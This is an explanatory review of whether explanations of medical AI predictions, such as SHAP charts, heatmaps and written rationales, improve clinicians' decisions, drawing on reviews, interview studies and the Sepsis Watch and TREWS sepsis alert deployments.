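# Why clinicians struggle to use explanations of medical AI under time pressure, and whether explanations improve their decisions

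## What an explanation of a medical prediction is, and how its effect is measured

An explanation of a medical prediction is information shown beside the prediction to tell the user why the model gave it. Methods for producing explanations are called explainable AI (XAI). In medicine, they usually accompany clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. Researchers developed these methods because many of the most accurate models are black boxes, meaning that a person who inspects one cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

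Suppose an emergency physician with four patients waiting opens the record of a fifth. The screen shows a 30% risk that this patient will deteriorate. A bar chart below shows that high lactate, often a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, added 12 percentage points to that estimate, and low blood pressure added 8. The physician may like having the chart. It may also change what she does next, for instance by prompting her to treat at once instead of waiting for another test. And it may make her right more often than the 30% figure alone would. Any of these effects can occur without the others, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from treating evidence that clinicians like explanations, or act differently because of them, as evidence that their decisions improve.

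### What appears beside the prediction

Some models need no added explanation because a user can trace every prediction back through the model itself. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) contrasts these glass-box models, such as a short set of weighted rules, with black boxes. With a black box, developers usually run a separate explanation method after the prediction, and the result explains the prediction for that one patient but not the model's general behavior. Five kinds of explanation recur in medical studies.

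| Kind of explanation | What the clinician sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for how far each input, such as a lab value, moved the prediction up or down | Whether the input causes the illness; how inputs acted in combination |
| Heatmap | A colored overlay on the image regions that influenced the output (Grad-CAM is a common way to compute one) | What the model picked up in that region, and why it counted |
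| Marked finding | A box, outline or arrow where the AI places an abnormality | How the model weighed the finding; anything it missed |
| Similar cases | Past patients who resemble the present one | Whether the resemblance is the kind that matters for the outcome |
| Written rationale | Reasons in sentences, now usually from a large language model | Any guarantee that the sentences describe what the model computed |

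Feature attribution is by far the most common kind of explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found feature importance in 58 of 82 user studies, and the most used method was SHAP, which produced the physician's bar chart. Heatmaps are the most common kind in imaging, although researchers dispute how well they reflect what a model computed. Showing similar cases is closer to how doctors talk about patients, but somebody has to define "similar", and Röber and colleagues note from earlier interviews that patients who look alike can have very different outcomes. Counterfactuals, a related kind of explanation, show the smallest change to a patient's data that would flip the prediction.

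The kinds of explanation also differ in what a clinician can do with them. A box around a suspected fracture shows her where to look, and she may see for herself that there is no fracture. A bar for a lactate value she has already read gives her information about the model but nothing new about the patient.

### How SHAP divides up a risk score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the calculation from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's prediction and a base value, which is the model's average prediction when none of the patient's inputs are known.

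Say the base value is 10%. If the model learns only that lactate is high, its prediction goes to 18%. If it learns only that blood pressure is low, the prediction goes to 14%. With both facts it reaches 30%. How much of the 20-point rise belongs to lactate depends on the order in which the facts arrive. If lactate comes first it adds 8 points (10 to 18), and blood pressure then adds 12 (18 to 30). If blood pressure comes first it adds 4 points (10 to 14), and lactate then adds 16 (14 to 30). SHAP averages over the two orders:

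- lactate: (8 + 16) / 2 = 12 points
- blood pressure: (12 + 4) / 2 = 8 points

The contributions sum to 20 percentage points, which raises the prediction from 10% to 30%. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that express a prediction as a sum of contributions, this is the only one with three reasonable properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, an absent input contributes nothing, and an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more.

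The lactate finding alone adds 8 points, and the blood pressure finding alone adds 4. The other 8 points of the rise appear only when both are present, and SHAP's averaging splits them evenly between the two. A physician might want to know that a third of the bar for lactate depends on the blood pressure, but the chart doesn't show it.

Real models have many more inputs. Ten inputs can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the average instead of working through every order. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so "lactate alone" means the model's average output over plausible values of everything else. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent of one another, although lactate and blood pressure are closely related in a patient going into shock. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation as a simpler approximation of the original model.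 Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, and an explanation can sound convincing without being faithful. For example, a language model can write a plausible paragraph that has little to do with how the risk score was calculated.

Even a perfectly faithful chart would leave the physician with most of her work, because it can accurately explain a wrong prediction. The method guarantees that the base value and the bars add up to the model's prediction, here 30%, but it cannot show whether the patient is actually in danger.

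The bars also don't identify causes. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP score for embryo quality or a woman's age is not evidence that changing that variable would change the chance of a birth. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, which modeled how patients respond to GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, likewise cautions that an influential input may simply be a marker of how severe the disease is. Doctors could easily misread lactate this way, because it can predict deterioration very well without being the thing they should treat.

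The chart also contains no recommendation, so a clinician who sees a 12-point bar for lactate must still decide whether to give fluids, repeat the test, or see this patient before the four who are waiting.

### Following good advice and refusing bad advice

In this research, reliance means following the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell right advice from wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite available evidence against it, makes over-reliance more likely.

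The easiest thing to count is how often clinicians agree with the AI, but this reveals very little about whether their decisions are correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds of cases. With that same agreement rate, people are right every time if they override the AI exactly when it is wrong, but in only a third of cases if they override it only when it is right.

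A better design records people's decisions before they see the AI's advice. Someone who was initially right can then keep their answer or switch to follow wrong advice, and someone who was initially wrong can accept or reject a correction. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses these four outcomes and notes that when the person and the AI agreed from the start, the final decision can't show whether the person relied on the AI.

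None of this isolates the explanation's effect. To do that, a study needs a prediction-only arm, in which people see the AI's answer without any reasons. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls the average difference in accuracy with and without the explanation its "behavioral value". *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a prediction-only arm. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses using forty patient records under three conditions: no AI, a recommended dose, and a recommended dose with an explanation. If the researchers had compared the explained dose only with no AI, they would have attributed any effect of the recommended dose itself to the explanation.

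The measured effect of an explanation can depend on what it is compared with. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction and heatmap together improved accuracy by 6 percentage points over no AI, but the heatmap added only 0.8 points to the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. When surgeons changed a decision in response to an explanation, they changed to a wrong answer 31% of the time.

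### How persuasion alone can raise accuracy

A prediction-only arm still leaves one trap. Explanations can raise accuracy without helping anybody recognize a mistake.

An explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more, even if they get no better at spotting its errors. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and its explanations make people switch to its answer in 10% of the cases where it is right and 10% of the cases where it is wrong. Eight decisions go from wrong to right and two go from right to wrong, so accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. If the AI were right only half the time, five decisions would improve and five would get worse, leaving accuracy unchanged. In general, the change in accuracy is *m*(2*a* − 1), where *m* is the share of decisions switched and *a* is the AI's accuracy, so agreeing more lowers accuracy when the AI is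 right less than half the time.

Researchers often decide how many wrong answers to include in an experiment, and that choice can make the same explanation look useful when there are few errors and useless when there are many.

If an explanation only makes clinicians agree with a reliable model more often, the 6-point gain would still leave patients better off on average, which is a reason for a hospital to accept it. But an instruction to follow the model might produce the same gain without giving clinicians a chart to read. Clinicians who agree more readily are also less likely to catch the model's errors, and catching those errors was a large part of the reason for showing them the model's reasoning.

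Showing people more of an AI's reasoning can raise their overall accuracy even when it makes them less likely to override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations. The fuller display raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 43.8% to 35.4%. Overall accuracy still rose by 5.1 percentage points because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If the AI had been right half the time, the same two changes would have raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

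The written explanations alone did slightly better, raising accuracy by 2.9 points averaged over both displays. The whole gain came from people following correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. They suggest this is because the explanations described how the system had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. The participants were not clinicians and the stakes were low, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a ward. But following the AI's advice more often could still raise accuracy there, because this requires only that the AI be right more often than not.

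Explanations designed to persuade seem to do no better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), about as many participants were more accurate than the AI when given a neutral explanation as when given only its prediction, and fewer were when given one designed to persuade. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the concern that, in medicine, a persuasive explanation can create unwarranted trust in the system even when its advice is wrong.

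### What reviews of the evidence have found

Most papers on explainable AI don't encounter these problems because they involve no users. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainability. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out.

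That figure is probably too low. The search used set phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", so it would miss an abstract that only mentions twelve radiologists. Suh and colleagues respond that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users. For papers at those conferences, that is likely the better estimate. Medicine is not obviously different. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues screened titles and abstracts specifically for user studies, yet 84 of the 274 healthcare papers they then read in full contained none.

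Many existing tests are small or superficial. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. In Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review, about half of the quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, a recent medical example, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP charts and gave them average scores between 3.60 and 4.60. The paper warns against taking these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

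Medical imaging has more studies of explanations with actual clinicians than any other field. Ud Din and colleagues found 51, after excluding 90 papers at the full-text stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. They rated 8 of the 51 at low risk of bias and 31 at high risk. Some of the high-risk ratings come from their rule that any study with fewer than ten clinicians is at high risk, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary, but the median study had only ten. In 21 of the 51, researchers collected opinions or had a few specialists review the explanations, without measuring whether diagnoses changed. Four of the 51 took place in real or near-real clinical work.

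The results in that review depend heavily on what the researchers measured. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported an improvement. For understanding, 25 of 33 did, though in one of the better studies 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood what they saw. Diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of 34 studies, but this count doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the review accepts comparisons with no AI as well as with unexplained AI. For example, its positive results include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although the heatmap accounted for only 0.8 points of that rise. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

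Ud Din and colleagues consider similar cases and counterfactuals more promising than heatmaps. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which 118 participants preferred counterfactuals on trust, understanding and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, and the experiment measured their opinions of the explanations, so the ranking is little more than a reasonable hypothesis.

Reviews that look beyond imaging report less positive results on trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies up to March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five, had no clear effect in three, and had effects that varied with the form of the explanation in two. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one included only two physicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial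 intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers studies up to May 2025 with at least 30 participants. Of its ten results on trust and related attitudes, four were increases, three were decreases and three showed no effect.

More trust is often not the better outcome, although a tally of this sort counts it as one. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the AI's advice was wrong, as good explanations should. In three others, clinicians accepted wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation. Jackson and colleagues therefore argue for "appropriate trust", meaning trust in proportion to how much the AI can improve on a clinician's unaided performance. By that standard, an expert is right to ignore a mediocre model, and a trainee is right to rely on a good one.

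The review also covered effects on performance. Of 13 studies, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with AI that offered no explanation. These studies are larger than most, but they share a weakness that matters for the physician with four patients waiting. Only two of the 45 studies in the review took place in real clinical environments, and nearly all the others were surveys or laboratory simulations. Many were vignette studies, in which clinicians decide on written or simulated cases without other demands on their time.

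## What critical-care clinicians say gets in the way

In 2019, Tonekaboni and colleagues asked ten clinicians familiar with AI-based clinical tools what they wanted from explanations. According to Röber and colleagues' summary, the clinicians valued importance scores for drawing their attention to the patient characteristics behind a prediction, and found similar cases less helpful. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that an accurate model was not enough and that each prediction should come with a certainty score.

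Clinicians still ask for that certainty score, and more recent interviews show more fully what makes an explanation hard to use on a busy ward. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Half of them had more than 20 years' experience. Eleven had used some form of decision support, often crude scoring rules, and the other three still charted observations on paper. None had used an AI-driven support tool, so their answers are mostly expectations, whereas the complaints of clinicians who work with installed sepsis alerts come from experience.

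### What the Australian clinicians saw

Each interview took place online and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. After general questions about decision support and trust, the clinicians looked at a prototype alert that gives up to eight hours' warning before a patient's vital signs trigger the hospital's early warning score, a tally of abnormal readings that prompts staff to respond. The screen listed the patients at risk, with their vital signs over the past 24 hours. It also showed the three factors that had contributed most to one patient's prediction, according to each of two explanation methods. The examples used records from two real patients whose deterioration the model had correctly predicted.

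Six of the 14 said that the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient and the decision are. A nurse contrasted moving a patient to another bed, which needs little explaining, with diagnosing a pneumonia that could be mistaken for chronic lung disease. Two said that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. The conversations were loosely structured, so clinicians who didn't raise a point did not necessarily disagree with it.

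Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less as clinicians get used to it. Participants said that explanations would help them trust a tool, and 11 said that trust would also grow with repeated use, as they saw how its predictions turned out. But none had used such a tool, and the researchers interviewed each person only once, so no participant could report from experience that explanations had become less important. The researchers inferred that decline, drawing on an existing theory that people first judge an algorithm by how useful it seems and later by how useful they have found it.

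The inference is plausible, and it would support showing explanations by default in the first months and letting experienced users hide them. Hiding them entirely would be risky, though.

A clinician who has stopped reading the explanations because the model is usually right won't see them when it makes a mistake.

### When two methods give different reasons

The screen showed two sets of factors to test reactions to the disagreement problem, in which two explanation methods give different reasons for the same prediction. The methods can disagree without either being faulty, because they may measure different things.

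Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 10% before it has any of her data. Fast breathing alone would raise the risk to 22%, and so would low oxygen alone. Together they raise it only to 23%, because they provide largely the same information. A fast heart rate adds 6 points regardless of the other findings, so a patient with all three has a predicted risk of 29%.

| Finding | Points added when the model knows nothing else | Points lost when only this finding is removed | SHAP score |
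|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 12 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Low oxygen | 12 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Fast heart rate | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Heart rate ranks last if a method adds each finding to an empty record, and first if it removes each finding from the full one. SHAP's averaging gives all three findings nearly equal scores. Every number in the table is correct, but a clinician who sees only a ranked list can't tell which calculation produced it.

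In the Australian interviews, the two explanation methods disagreed more about one patient than the other. For the first, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the other method's three factors didn't include it. For the second, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

This did not worry the clinicians much. Three said different explanations could lead them to the same decision, as different pieces of evidence often do in medicine. Six said they cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it is up to the staff to work out what is wrong with the patient.

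That attitude makes sense if the main purpose of an alert is to get somebody to the bedside. But the clinicians' tolerance depended on the prediction being accurate, which nobody knows when an alert arrives. Because both predictions in the interviews were correct, Rahman and colleagues could not observe what clinicians do with conflicting reasons for a false alarm. A reliable reason would be more useful to a physician deciding whether to leave four other patients for a false alarm than in either of the cases they studied.

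### Time to read

Seven of the 14 Australian clinicians wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and five wanted to take them in at a glance. One doctor said a display that took a long time to use would be "wasteful or distracting you from a patient". A senior nurse who was describing where the explanation should appear on the screen broke off to ask, "do you want the explanation?" Yet seven participants also hoped that AI explanations would help them cope with too much information, which an explanation can do only if it saves more attention than it takes to read.

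It is less clear which format does this best. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 US clinicians, about four fifths of them nurses, about a model that reads an intensive care admission note and predicts whether the patient will die in the hospital. The participants compared four kinds of explanation:

- highlighted words from LIME, a method that alters or removes words and records how the prediction changes
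- highlighted words based on the model's attention weights, internal numbers that control how much each word influences the processing of the others
- three similar past patients
- a written rationale from the language model GPT-4, with its top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome

Fifteen participants liked the written rationales best, 12 preferred LIME's highlights, and none chose the attention highlights. Ten of the 15 who chose rationales thought they would save considerable or significant time, as did nine of the 12 who chose LIME. These are survey respondents' guesses about their own favorite format, and Hou and Wang did not time anyone making a decision.

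One participant chose highlighting because of the setting: "Highlight saves time and we need that." With more time, they would have wanted the deeper reasoning in a written rationale. A hospital that installed the most popular format from this survey could easily get one better suited to planning after surgery than to an emergency.

### Reasons that don't fit clinical thinking

Clinicians want an explanation to resemble their own reasoning. In the Australian interviews, 12 of the 14 clinicians linked their trust to whether the tool agreed with how they saw the patient. A neonatal doctor preferred one method's factors to the other's because "it fits with my ground truth". Three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said information presented out of context could make a clinician less certain.

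Some explanations highlight irrelevant words. In Hou and Wang's survey, 21 of the 32 participants complained that the attention highlights had little to do with whether the patient would die. The highlighted words included "of" and "with".

A good match with clinical thinking is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Hou and Wang counted comments as praise for accuracy when participants said an explanation fitted their expectations, and the written rationales did well by that standard. But GPT-4 wrote the rationales about a different model's prediction, so even a perfect match with a nurse's reasoning would not mean they described how that model reached its prediction.

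A model can help most when it is right and the physician has misjudged the patient, but she is also least likely to agree with it then, because its reasons will probably look wrong to her at first. Four of the Australian participants said that a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as reinforce it.

The Dutch interviews by Röber and colleagues included 11 clinicians from fields such as general practice, oncology and surgery, but none from critical care. These clinicians tended to prefer importance scores to counterfactuals or sets of rules, because they could understand a bar chart at a glance. But that simplicity made some of them suspicious. One asked, "is it really then that simple?", and another found such a chart almost "not believable" for a complex decision.

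Röber and colleagues argue that a simple chart may give inexperienced users a false sense of understanding, while experienced users dismiss it. The interviews support the point about experienced users' suspicion, but the point about false understanding comes from the researchers and earlier literature.

Hou and Wang's participants ranked similar cases last for use in real clinical settings, although this kind of explanation should suit doctors and nurses, who often reason from cases they remember. Fourteen participants wanted better explanations from this method, such as closer matches on the patient's main complaint. Still, more participants said their trust increased with similar cases and written rationales than with either kind of highlighting.

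A more serious problem was that the software chose these cases only from past patients who had the outcome the model predicted. If the model predicted death, the clinician saw three similar patients who had died, even if most of the similar patients in the records had survived. A clinician could reasonably take these cases as evidence for the prediction, but if the model had predicted survival, the software would have shown three survivors instead. Hou and Wang suggest combining written rationales with retrieved cases, but this would help only if the cases included patients with both outcomes.

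### Factors clinicians already know or can't change

An explanation can be faithful and easy to read without being useful to the reader. In the study of the Australian prototype, a senior nurse pointed out that staff already know that patients who stay longer are at greater risk of complications, so naming length of stay as a factor adds little. Staff also can't change how long a patient has already been in the hospital. Ten of the 14 participants wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate or blood pressure. A junior nurse wanted to be told that the pattern suggested sepsis, instead of seeing a temperature or heart rate flagged.

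Developers may not see this as their problem. Mingels (2026) reanalyzed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians emphasized how to use the output and act on it within their existing work, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics. This contrast is an interpretation of interviews that originally asked what information people needed, but it fits what the Australian clinicians said directly. A developer may believe that an accuracy figure and a chart of factors make the tool transparent, while the nurse using it still doesn't know whether to call a doctor.

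Some of the things clinicians ask for, such as a likely diagnosis or a suggested test, are further advice rather than explanation, and that advice can also be wrong. Not all clinicians want it. One senior doctor in the Australian interviews would trust the tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

### What the model never saw

Twelve of the 14 Australian clinicians said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and weigh the explanation against everything else they knew. Nine wanted the tool to include information beyond vital signs, such as medical history and other illnesses. Rahman and colleagues add that in children's wards this could include parents' concerns. They also say that a changed reading might have an ordinary cause, such as a drug or the patient moving. Two of the Dutch clinicians worried about losing touch with patients' wishes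 and beliefs, which one called "soft features" that the data do not capture.

A faithful explanation can't mention a drug if the model never received the drug chart, but it might still help the clinician notice the omission. For example, if a nurse has just given a drug that speeds up the heart and an alert lists heart rate as its main factor, she can see that the drug, rather than deterioration, may have triggered it. A risk score alone would not have shown her this. This seems to be one of the better arguments for showing the factors behind an alert in intensive care, though we can't tell from these interviews whether clinicians would make that connection under pressure.

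Supplying the missing context would also make the display longer. The Australian clinicians asked for trends, medical history, levels of certainty and warnings about possible bias, and many wanted all this to be quick to read. Rahman and colleagues recommend a short summary with further detail on request. That is a sensible compromise, but a clinician in a hurry may never open the detail and could miss a fact that would have changed her mind.

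### Training and responsibility

Researchers make the case for training more than clinicians do. Some of the Dutch interviewees worried that younger colleagues, who will develop their expertise alongside AI, might become less critical of it. Röber and colleagues cite this concern and the lack of compulsory teaching about AI in Dutch medical education, and conclude that clinicians need training before they use these tools. Without it, they argue, users may mistake an influential factor for a cause, and the profession may split into people who trust AI too readily and people who refuse to use it. The interviews did not test whether training would prevent either outcome.

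Some of the Australian participants suggested that explanations are mainly for junior staff, which would make training even more important. A junior nurse may learn from seeing which factors drove an alert, but she is less likely than a senior colleague to recognize when those factors are misleading.

A clinician can trust a tool and still be uneasy about taking responsibility for its advice. One Dutch interviewee asked how a doctor could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision "when it's not your own thought". Only one person put it this way, but Mingels describes a related problem in which clinicians largely leave trust and accountability to institutions, and report little legal or organizational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors when they use AI.

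An explanation might ease this by giving the clinician reasons to record for her decision, but it might also make her position worse. If she overrides an alert that came with persuasive reasons and the patient then deteriorates, those reasons will be in the record. A junior doctor in the Australian interviews expected something similar between colleagues, saying that AI output would become a bargaining chip because people trust data in black and white more than somebody's intuition.

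Three of the eight Dutch clinicians who discussed trust said trust would come automatically once a device had been tested, certified and approved. They compared this to trusting laboratory results without knowing exactly how the equipment works. For them, an explanation beside each prediction may matter less than evidence that somebody competent has checked the tool.

### Why trust ratings don't show better decisions

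A much larger study seems to contradict the Australian clinicians, who put accurate predictions ahead of good explanations. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to evaluate 16 written scenarios about clinical AI, which varied in eight respects, including the system's stated accuracy and its explainability. Explainability affected trust about six times as much as stated accuracy did (coefficients of 0.63 and 0.10).

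In other studies, by contrast, health professionals discussing or ranking their reasons for trust put other factors ahead of explainability. *Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, 2026), which used six interviews and 41 questionnaires, found that clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability. The sample came mostly from one Spanish region, and Cadena-Yanez and colleagues note that recruiting by email may have attracted people already interested in AI. *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, an interview study, likewise describes accuracy and reliability as the core prerequisites for trust.

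The two sets of results may be compatible. People often don't know what sways their judgments, so clinicians could sincerely rank accuracy first and still respond more strongly to an explanation. An accuracy percentage in a scenario is also much weaker evidence than a record of good performance in practice. One doctor in the Australian interviews would trust a system more quickly if it had consistently outperformed clinicians in a hospital like the doctor's own. The size of each effect also depends on how the scenarios varied. A difference between 90% and 92% accuracy, for example, would be unlikely to have much effect.

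The other results from Ríos-Díaz are a reason to interpret the explainability effect cautiously. A familiar interface raised trust slightly more than explainability did (coefficient 0.71), and agreement among the team raised it about as much as explainability (0.64). A familiar interface can make a tool easier to use, but it isn't evidence that a particular prediction is right. If explainability affects trust in a similar way, clinicians may be responding more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

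Even a large, real rise in trust would not show that clinicians decide better, because these ratings don't separate trust in good advice from trust in bad advice. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with kidney specialists and obstetricians, clinicians became significantly more confident with the AI's help, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. The study compared clinicians' performance with and without the AI, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanations.

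People may like an explanation without acting differently because of it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested explanations for advice about staff rosters rather than patient care. Participants valued the explanations, and eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at them and less at the roster. But they accepted no more of the advice than they did without explanations, and were no more confident in their decisions.

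Clinicians can also keep trusting an AI after seeing evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI's classification of patients into two types, but the treatment had the same effect on both. The physicians generally trusted the classification and struggled to learn from the results they saw. In one of the two experiments, the treatment did nothing for either type, and the physicians failed to notice.

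## Sepsis alerts in daily hospital use

None of the Australian clinicians had used an AI-driven alert, but by early 2019 clinicians at two US hospitals had worked with one for months. Both tools were for sepsis, an abnormal reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Sepsis kills more patients in US hospitals than any other condition.

Explanations are hard to use in sepsis care because physicians have little time to read them. Current guidelines recommend giving antibiotics ideally within an hour of recognizing probable sepsis, according to the 2026 review *Sepsis*. The signs are also ambiguous. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) points out that doctors have no single standard for diagnosing sepsis, and that experts who reviewed patient cases often disagreed.

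Alerts also tend to arrive while the physician is busy with something else. An earlier pop-up at Duke University Hospital appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff canceled 86% of the notifications. Few staff will read the reasons for such an alert if they have to click to see them.

### Sepsis Watch: a phone call in place of an explanation

Sendak and colleagues helped build Duke's next attempt, Sepsis Watch. Every hour, a deep learning model estimated each emergency patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within four hours. The emergency physicians never saw these estimates. A rapid response nurse working elsewhere in the hospital monitored them on an iPad that showed each patient as a colored card. Black meant the patient already met the criteria, red meant high risk, and orange and yellow meant lower risk.

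A card turned red when the score passed 60%, but only one in five patients flagged at that threshold had sepsis. Anyone who read the score as the probability of sepsis would have greatly overestimated the risk.

The nurse phoned the attending physician about every black or red card. The physician made the diagnosis, and if the patient needed treatment, the nurse tracked each step until it was complete. During the pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria and 7 were at high risk, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025).

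The developers did not try to explain individual scores. Sendak and colleagues argue that the rules for treating sepsis are the same whatever its cause, and, like some of the Dutch clinicians, they compare the model to laboratory tests. Staff instead got a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, laid out like a drug label. It listed the model's accuracy and the settings where nobody had tested it, and warned that the model gives no rationale for high scores. The iPad showed clinical data such as lactate, but not which values had raised the score.

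For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019. The nurses had worked out for themselves that the calls went better when they read the patient's chart first, grouped several patients into one call and avoided shift changes. One nurse would mention the patient's cough and the tests the physician had already ordered, then ask, "Are you thinking sepsis?"

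The reasons that physicians heard came from what nurses had found in the chart, and may have had little to do with how the model reached its score. Some physicians asked why the model rated a patient who didn't look septic as high risk. One nurse said, "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way."

Sendak and colleagues conclude that an explanation is necessary for a clinical decision but not for a model's output, and that turning the output into a decision takes a lot of work. At Duke, nurses did much of that work for the physicians.

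Physicians said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a phone call, but one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". A nurse might wait an hour or two to reach a physician who was resuscitating a patient. Some nurses also waited for more information to appear in the chart before calling, which shortened the early warning the model was supposed to provide.

### TREWS: reasons on the screen

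At Johns Hopkins, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) sent alerts directly to the clinicians treating the patient. It flagged patients in the electronic health record and prompted the physician to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. The alert page listed the measurements the model had used, with a star beside the most important ones.

The software chose the stars by replacing each value with the population average and recalculating the patient's risk. If replacing lactate changed the risk more than replacing any other value, lactate got a star. The page didn't show how much each value mattered.

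Fast breathing and low oxygen might both go without a star because they overlap, as with the removal method in the earlier example of three vital signs.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. Competing demands left them little time to explore features such as the stars. None fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly assumed that TREWS checked readings against fixed limits, as the hospital's old alert had done. The clinicians didn't think understanding the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions. One physician thought it would be more than enough to know that the tool used machine learning and "does data mining".

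Clinicians trusted TREWS for other reasons. They had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patients, and colleagues or department heads had recommended it. Many wanted to know how the developers had tested it, and one emergency physician would check whether the test population "looks like the patients that I'm treating". They could also question the developers and ask for changes.

The timing of the alerts may have mattered as much as any of these. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. A physician who doubted an alert could therefore check the patient for signs of illness. With an earlier alert, she would have had less to check, and the stars might have mattered more. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested evidence from a clinical trial, or the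 experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis.

TREWS also benefited from comparison with the old alert. Everyone interviewed preferred TREWS, and one physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept telling clinicians to reorder lactate.

Henry and colleagues also report figures from a two-year follow-up study of five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Among patients with sepsis, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

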